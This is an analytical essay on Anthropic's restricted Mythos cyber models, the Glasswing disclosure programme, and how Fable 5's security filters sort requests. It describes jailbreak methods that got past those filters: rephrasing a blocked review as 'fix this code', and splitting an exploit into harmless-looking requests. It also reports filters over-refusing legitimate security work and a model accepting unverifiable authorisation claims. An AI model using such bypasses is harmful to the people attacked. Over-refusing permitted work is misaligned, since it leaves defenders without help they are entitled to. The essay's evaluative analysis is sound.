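Anthropic tried to keep attackers from using Claude Mythos Preview from the start by choosing who got access. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners that would use it for defence, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

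Anthropic believed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had no safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous uses. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed both. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will later let people check that it knew the details in April.

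### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Most people couldn't test these claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected the model was overhyped and complained that it wasn't clear what part humans had played in the discoveries.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was given access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody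 was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

The announcement had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the two separately, combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index for exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older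 tests.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on the search, with Anthropic paying for much of it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

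Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploiting flaws probably explains this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The advantage matters because people have to check whatever a model reports.

### What ends the head start

Project Glasswing resembles the embargo in coordinated disclosure. Its partners got early access to a model that finds and exploits flaws, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable.

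On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), possibly without safeguards. Epoch's index suggests a similar date. If other developers kept to the earlier trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 (confidence interval July 2026 to May 2027).

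An ordinary embargo ends when the fix comes out or the deadline passes, but Anthropic set no deadline and no target for repairs. It made general release depend on having safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had such safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public with filters that block dual-use security work. Only chosen organisations could still use the model without those filters.

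This condition has little to do with whether the flaws have been fixed, since the safeguards could be ready while most are still open. If another company released an equally capable model without safeguards, continuing to withhold Mythos Preview would protect hardly anyone and would keep a useful tool from defenders outside the program. An embargo on a single flaw loses its purpose in the same way once attackers are using that flaw.

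Some people think the embargo was already becoming less effective. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy about individual flaws matters much less than it used to, because attackers can find them with their own models instead of waiting for someone to publish them. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, expected open models to catch up within one to three months.

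He is probably right about flaws that widely available models find easily. How much the head start helped defenders therefore depends on Epoch's unresolved question. If older models could have found most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, attackers could search for them from the beginning, but lacked a model that could turn them into working exploits as reliably. Defenders would still have had a real advantage, but a smaller one than the announcement implied.

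### From discovery to repair

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to the company's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

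Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. But companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so the rise in published flaws that Epoch counted suggests that partners were fixing a lot of what they found.

The public record is much better for open-source software, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published running totals. The model first produces a list of possible flaws, called candidates. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers, who normally get 90 days to fix the flaw. By May, people had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real flaws, but that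 only 62.4% of the 1,752 were high or critical.

This work is slow, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Some maintainers asked for the model's findings straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, apparently more than two thirds of all the reports it had made by then.

Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them through 2 November. The November count of candidates below comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use.

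| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and the number of known patches grew by about 23 a week. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most maintainers still had time left in their 90 days. By November, that period had long passed for every flaw in the May column. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those flaws, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had no known patch.

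Some of the 967 must be duplicates, mistakes or bugs that maintainers reasonably decided not to fix. Anthropic also misses some fixes, because projects don't always announce them. But these are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

VulnCheck's own summary is harsher, counting only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. This comparison seems unfair, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as everything the model suggested before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's itemised public list, which records far fewer fixes than the dashboard total. Cornelißen compared the list with the dashboard and also thinks part of the criticism misreads the numbers.

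The complaint about record-keeping is better founded. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic published the list on 22 May and didn't update it until about the start of September. Outsiders couldn't follow the repairs for over three months, even though the program was justified on the grounds that time was short.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers had little interest in those flaws.

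### The shortage of people to fix things

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects relying on volunteers, who have to work through reports from outsiders.

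How quickly a project can fix the flaws an AI finds depends heavily on the size of its team. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that Mozilla's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers roughly two months. The pseudonymous pancake maintains radare2, a program for taking software apart, as a hobby and mostly alone. In October, pancake signed the project up for a free scanner that Anthropic had just opened to open-source maintainers. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived. Each included steps to reproduce the flaw, and pancake found no false alarms among them. Radare2's rules call for fixing and publishing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

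pancake had already fixed everything that turned up through early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security program. This is some evidence that Anthropic's newer models really had become better at finding flaws, though pancake gives a lot of the credit to the software around the model. Curl's experience was worse: according to VulnCheck, it rejected 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), by Katie Moussouris, describes getting patches to users as a second bottleneck. She argues that telling people to patch faster won't work when the queue is ten times longer than last year's, and recommends exposing fewer systems to attack and getting better at noticing break-ins. The most recent Verizon report supports her concern. Intruders got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from roughly 5% in 2023, and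 mostly used flaws that already had a patch. Since attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, a surge in patches could make organisations that are slow to install them less safe for a while.

### The US clearinghouse

The US government also tried to deal with the backlog. An executive order of 2 June called for a central clearinghouse to collect reports of AI-found flaws, remove duplicates, check the rest and get the most dangerous flaws fixed first. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

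The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Pentagon, and reports come in through a platform at CERT/CC. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials planned to use Mythos to search for flaws and to have government and industry engineers work on the fixes. They also said that Gold Eagle depended on an information-sharing law due to expire in September. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA means it to supplement the private sector's work. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way to coordinate companies without directing them to fix anything.

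Security experts were mostly unimpressed by the clearinghouse. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well and the government should restore CISA's lost staff instead. Moussouris doubted CERT/CC had the money for enough analysts, and said a shortage could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She also thought a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target for adversaries". Researchers trusted CERT/CC and CISA, she said, but had no such relationship with the Treasury. Three private schemes with overlapping aims had started in the previous few months.

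Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, the company behind one of those schemes. He thought the worry about false reports was a bit out of date, because organisations had become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. This could help operators of industrial equipment that is hard to patch. But Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* warns that a central office can't rank repairs in one order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

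Judging by Anthropic's figures, Gold Eagle's sorting would help only modestly. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's nearly 38,000 findings, and most of the findings that outside firms checked were real. There would be more duplicates across different companies' scans, so removing them is worthwhile. But the worst shortage was of people to write and test fixes, and Gold Eagle will do little to relieve it unless its engineers do a large share of that work.

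### Who was left out

All eleven partners named at launch are based in the United States. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and brought in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

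Anthropic didn't name the new members, so outsiders can't tell which countries and industries still had nobody in the program. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing sources, that the new members included the security firms Netskope and Rubrik. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had Claude Mythos Preview.

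The best argument for such a short list is that fixes to widely used software also protect people outside Glasswing. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small school on another continent is safer as soon as its browser updates. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their software makes good use of this, but it doesn't protect a regional hospital's custom software or a badly configured network.

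Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that large American banks passed findings on to community and regional banks that had no access to the model. Anthropic had at first required partners to keep their findings inside the program, but it later let them inform regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. The original rule was a mistake if the aim was to make good use of a short head start, because it slowed the spread of information to defenders who couldn't run the model themselves.

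The large partners seem to have used their head start, but volunteers used much less of it because they received reports faster than they could handle them. Anthropic's spending may have made this worse. It offered $100 million in credits to run the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a person still has to check that they don't break anything. Defenders also lost some time when the government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos models offline in June and relaxed the order only weeks later.

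A longer embargo would have helped these maintainers only if they also had more people. An open release in April would have given many more defenders the model, but it would also have sent maintainers even more reports and given attackers the ability to exploit the flaws still waiting to be fixed. On the evidence so far, withholding the model was reasonable, and Anthropic's bigger failure was to pay for so much searching for flaws without arranging for enough work on fixing them.

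### Wider access by August

Anthropic widened access on 21 August by letting Enterprise customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through Claude Security. Customers get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a model is most dangerous when users can prompt it directly, and much less so when they receive only a finished product such as a patch or a security alert.

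Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way. It set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, this time with patching as a main purpose. Individual security teams could already apply for looser filters on Anthropic's weaker models, and the company promised to add Mythos-class models to that scheme later.

Limiting what users receive doesn't keep every attacker out. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so a criminal with a business account could upload somebody else's project and get a list of its flaws. The criminal would then need another way to write the exploits, the task at which Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead of other models.

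## How Claude Fable 5's filters sort security requests

Writing exploits is also the main thing Anthropic tries to stop people from doing with Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the filters on security requests. At launch, only Project Glasswing partners could use it for security work.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argues that this is a far better experience than a refusal. It also makes strict filters easier to justify, because a blocked defender still gets some help. But Opus 4.8 has filters too. In the CyberDualEval tests, it refused most requests for a proof of concept, so it may well refuse a penetration tester whose request to Fable 5 was flagged.

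### The four categories

Anthropic later published the list its classifiers work from, which sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, running servers that control hacked machines | They help attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, moving between machines in a network, writing exploits | Professionals do this work every day, but it imitates real attacks |
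| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | It helps defence more often than attack |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart | It improves security and is very hard to abuse |

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block every request in the first two categories and none in the last. It expects many low-risk requests to get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of them.

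Among the older attack tools, SATAN's scanning would count as low-risk dual use, Metasploit's exploits as high-risk, and Cobalt Strike's main function, controlling hacked machines, as prohibited. The benign list includes defensive configuration and malware analysis, the tasks that the 2024 models most often refused to help students with in the defence contest.

Some of the prohibited tasks have legitimate uses. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, and a red team hired to test a company's alarms may need to do both. Anthropic prohibits these tasks anyway because they could do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

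Fable 5's filters can't determine who is doing a high-risk task or what authorisation they have, so Anthropic blocks these tasks for everyone until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier release, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but thought it was worthwhile to make the model's other abilities widely available.

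The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get only slightly past the filter. With a wide margin, the user will probably get only harmless help that the filter blocked as a precaution, such as finding an easy flaw. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as this minor kind, including the one from Amazon's researchers that led the US government to restrict the model.

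This argument works best for jailbreaks that make a request look only slightly safer than it is. A wide margin presumably helps much less against one that makes an exploit look like ordinary programming.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic treats finding a flaw more leniently than exploiting it because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do. Security researchers publish vulnerabilities for the same reason. An exploit saves an attacker a lot of difficult work, but does little for a defender who already knows about the flaw beyond confirming it.

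Anthropic's own testing supports the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions of the two models, describes a test in which models searched 228 open-source projects for a flaw and tried to exploit it. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on only four.

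In another test, the models had to turn crashes already found in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131.

So a filter that blocks exploits withholds the ability that sets the strongest model apart, but a filter that blocks flaw finding does not, because a weaker model finds flaws about as well. However, the first test pointed the models at places in the code where crashes were known to occur, so it may not show which model is best at finding deeply hidden flaws.

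Anthropic worries about those hidden flaws too. It lets Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can find, but it puts finding flaws those models would miss, which it calls "high-uplift", in the high-risk category. This distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because a request to find vulnerabilities in some code doesn't show how well hidden they are, and nobody knows until the search is over. Even a classifier that reads the answer would have to judge whether the other models could have found the same flaws. In practice, the first Fable 5 filters blocked flaw finding fairly broadly.

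### Rating requests by their content

In February 2026, four months before Fable 5 came out, Linder and colleagues proposed a more detailed way to write such rules. Security experts rate each request on five properties, ignoring any purpose the user gives. The table applies these properties to two requests. The first is one of the paper's examples, which asks to scan a private program for a standard list of common web flaws, and the second is a longer version that also asks for exploits.

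| Property | What it measures | Scan for flaws | Scan and write exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Low to medium | Medium or higher |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer shows | Routine professional work | Experienced specialist |
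| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant | Little more than the scan alone |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common | Occasional |

Linder and colleagues give the two ratings for contribution and call a similar scan "quite common". The other entries are plausible readings of their definitions, and experts could disagree about them. The risk in particular depends on the program, since a flaw in a hospital's power controls is worse than one in a photo gallery.

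A company has to choose a rule for using the five ratings to decide whether to allow a request. The strictest rule in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The scan could pass that rule, but the exploit request almost certainly wouldn't. A company with more tolerance for risk could allow both.

This method's main advantage is that it can separate requests that a list of topics would treat alike. For example, two prompts are about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class. The experts rated the Windows prompt low risk and quite common, because ordinary programs start automatically all the time and antivirus software would probably detect abuse. They rated the Cisco prompt medium risk and quite uncommon.

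Anthropic's categories are cruder, but they are based on a similar comparison of how much an answer helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The two methods differ most in what counts as difficult. Linder and colleagues define technical complexity independently of what current models can do, so a flaw that takes an expert to find keeps its rating even after every model can find it. Under Anthropic's rule, the same flaw moves from high-risk to low-risk once other widely available models can find it. Anthropic's approach is better for estimating uplift, but it must be updated constantly.

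The framework also leaves a lot of practical work undone. Experts rated the prompts by hand, but a working filter would need to do this automatically. Even experienced people disagreed about some ratings. The rating for how often honest users make a request was especially subjective, and the researchers suggest that companies measure this from real data.

Neither method detects intent, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming, as GTG-1002's operators did, to work for a security firm. Anthropic had reason not to rely on the model's own judgement of such claims, because in its tests Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

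Filters like these block the people whose legitimate work most resembles an attack. A more accurate classifier wouldn't fix this, since even a perfect one would block every penetration tester.

### Tests and complaints

Before the June release, Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned off. The model made no progress on any of them, but nobody was trying to get past the filters. In a separate bug bounty, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a range of harmful tasks, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first test. Another outside partner sent single requests for help with attacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

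Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

These results are good evidence that the filters stopped simple misuse, but they don't show how many defenders were blocked. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters. That figure includes the filters for biology and chemistry and those against people trying to copy the model. But most people use Fable 5 for work such as programming and office tasks, so security and biology could easily make up only a few percent of sessions. The filters could therefore have diverted almost every security request and still triggered in under 5% of sessions.

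Some security professionals thought that was roughly what was happening. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, saying Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said asking it to "write secure code" set off the filters. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), similarly described the model as lacking cyber capabilities.

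Two people's complaints can't show how often this happens, and annoyed people are more likely to post. But Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes secure coding, so Suiche's example was a mistake by the company's standards too. The problem then got worse for a while. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5's return on 1 July to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had used, and warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

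### Fable 5.1 allows flaw finding

Anthropic loosened the rules on 1 September with Fable 5.1, which lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It had already made this change in Opus 5. An Opus model still receives requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software.

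The last restriction exists because defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished product. This rule is much easier to apply than the one about high-uplift flaws, because a filter can detect whether the user has supplied source code. But it is only a rough guide to who is asking. React's source code is public, so an attacker could ask Fable 5.1 to look for the next React2Shell, and a hospital that wants to check a product it has bought may have only the binary.

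Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives 60% as both the fall in false positives and the average fall in interventions per session that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect. Both figures could be right if nearly all the interventions were mistakes, as we would expect because attackers are rare. Otherwise, correct blocks would also have had to fall by about 60%.

Part of the drop also came from a rule change. Requests to find flaws in source code used to trigger the filter and no longer do, which would reduce blocks even if the classifier were no better at telling requests apart. But the filter did improve somewhat on work that Anthropic had always meant to allow. On a sample of purely defensive sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model is better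 at hacking.

The change probably had a commercial motive too. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Defenders who switch to another provider don't benefit from better filters on Claude.

Fable 5.1 uses two filters. The first, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity as it works and flags anything related to security. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, partly based on the probe's result. The slower second check therefore runs on only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the second filter mainly on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, since these would allow the most widespread abuse.

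Outside testers found that the filters held up well against direct requests but less well when the testers split up the work. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, the testers broke the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, which the filters allowed. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical attack steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

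Catching an attack split into many harmless-looking requests takes controls that look across those requests, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. In June, Anthropic tried to provide for this by requiring all customers of its Mythos-class models, including businesses, to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. Businesses objected to losing their privacy, and Anthropic is now building a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This exemption is a real concession to companies with confidential code, but it leaves Anthropic with less information for spotting split attacks.

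Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5.1 is no more help on security tasks than Opus 4.8, because the filters triggered throughout the hacking tests. That conclusion is convincing for exploits but less so for source-code searches, because Fable 5.1 now carries those out itself.

### Fable 5.2

The November models kept the same design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. The version open to everyone has strong security and biology filters, and organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for the other. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes the second version's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

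Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the underlying model also got better at finding flaws. If Fable 5.2 follows the September rule on source code, both attackers and defenders get that improvement. The case for allowing flaw finding was partly that weaker models were just as good at it, so Anthropic would need to check whether that is still true for each new model.

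A filter may also refuse requests that its rules allow. Opus 5 allows users to look for flaws in source code at every level of access, but its successor, Opus 5.5, refused nearly half of CyberDualEval's requests to find and explain a flaw.

### Weaker models and the release pause

A developer can release a model that is worse at the dangerous task instead of filtering a strong one. One way to do this is to leave exploit writing out of the model's training. Opus 5 has the mix of skills this approach would aim for. Anthropic found it better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws, but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

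A missing skill has a big advantage over a filter because a jailbreak can't unlock something the model doesn't know how to do. The skill would also stay missing from a downloaded open-weight model, at least until someone trained it back in. But Opus 5 was only weaker at exploitation. It still wrote working exploits in more than half of the Firefox attempts, and Anthropic gave it almost the same filters as Fable 5. Leaving out exploit training could also make a model worse at defence, because writing an exploit is a good way to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

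On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, the company had considered the filters robust enough for public release, and by September it had found no jailbreak of the most serious kind. Filters good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, because the same small number of missed attackers can do more damage with a stronger model.

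The pause hurts defenders more than a diverted request does. A programmer whose harmless question goes to Opus 4.8 can still use Fable for everything else, but a pause withholds the entire next model from the public, including capabilities unrelated to security. That may be the right choice if the filters would miss dangerous requests. If the main problem is that they block too many harmless ones, releasing the model and continuing to improve the filters would make more sense.

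## The "fix this code" dispute and the export controls on Fable 5

Fable 5's first filters blocked a fairly broad range of requests to find flaws but allowed ordinary programming help, including repairs. Amazon researchers found that asking the model to repair code could get around this block. Their report led the US government to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

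### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government several times beforehand and heard no objection. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials that Thursday evening about a report in which its researchers had got past the model's filters. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

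On Friday, 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unexplained national security threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

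The order didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls for checking nationality.

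On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What the researchers asked for

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report came from Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion, which she published on the website of her company, Luta Security.

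The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's description sounds a little more serious. The company says Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that several people familiar with Amazon's concerns also said the concerns centred on the model writing proofs of concept.

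These descriptions may well refer to the same thing. To test a security fix, a programmer gives the program the input that used to trigger the flaw and checks that it no longer does. The same test triggers the flaw in the old version, so it is also a proof of concept. An attacker would usually have to do more work to make it useful against a real target.

### How a repair gives away the flaw

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the repair shows where the flaw was. Suppose a program has room for a 64-character name but doesn't check a name's length before storing it. The repaired version has a new line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which part was wrong and what sort of input would trigger the flaw.

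Attackers already learn from published patches in this way, but defenders can install those patches. If a model privately repairs a copy of someone else's open-source program, the user may be the only person who knows about the flaw. An honest user sends the repair to the maintainers, but an attacker can keep it secret and attack everyone still running the old version.

The wording of the request is little evidence of an attack, because programmers constantly ask models to fix code, usually for bugs unrelated to security. Anthropic counts debugging and the repair of "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign. That category doesn't cover code with a well-hidden flaw, which a filter can't recognise in advance.

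### The case for stopping the model

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. It therefore had a commercial reason to keep quiet, which makes its concern more credible, although its motives remain unclear. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. As of 15 June, *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic.

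One administration official said no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so the government could harden its own security. Officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

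There was a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Outsiders had got past the filters within days, and the model behind those filters was better at exploiting flaws than any other. The flaws in the report were easy to find, but if the filters let through any request for a repair, Fable 5 might also have found and fixed a flaw that weaker models would miss. Anthropic's account of its investigation doesn't mention testing this.

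The government could also have cited better evidence than Amazon's. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its own safety report on Fable 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. A jailbreak that works on long tasks is more worrying than one that produces a few repairs, because an attacker could hand much more of the work to the model.

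But the order fit none of these concerns well. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak while foreign defenders lost the model. The order also took Mythos 5 away from trusted partners, even though Mythos 5 never had the filters that the Amazon researchers bypassed. Because the letter didn't explain the government's concern, Anthropic had to work out for itself what to fix.

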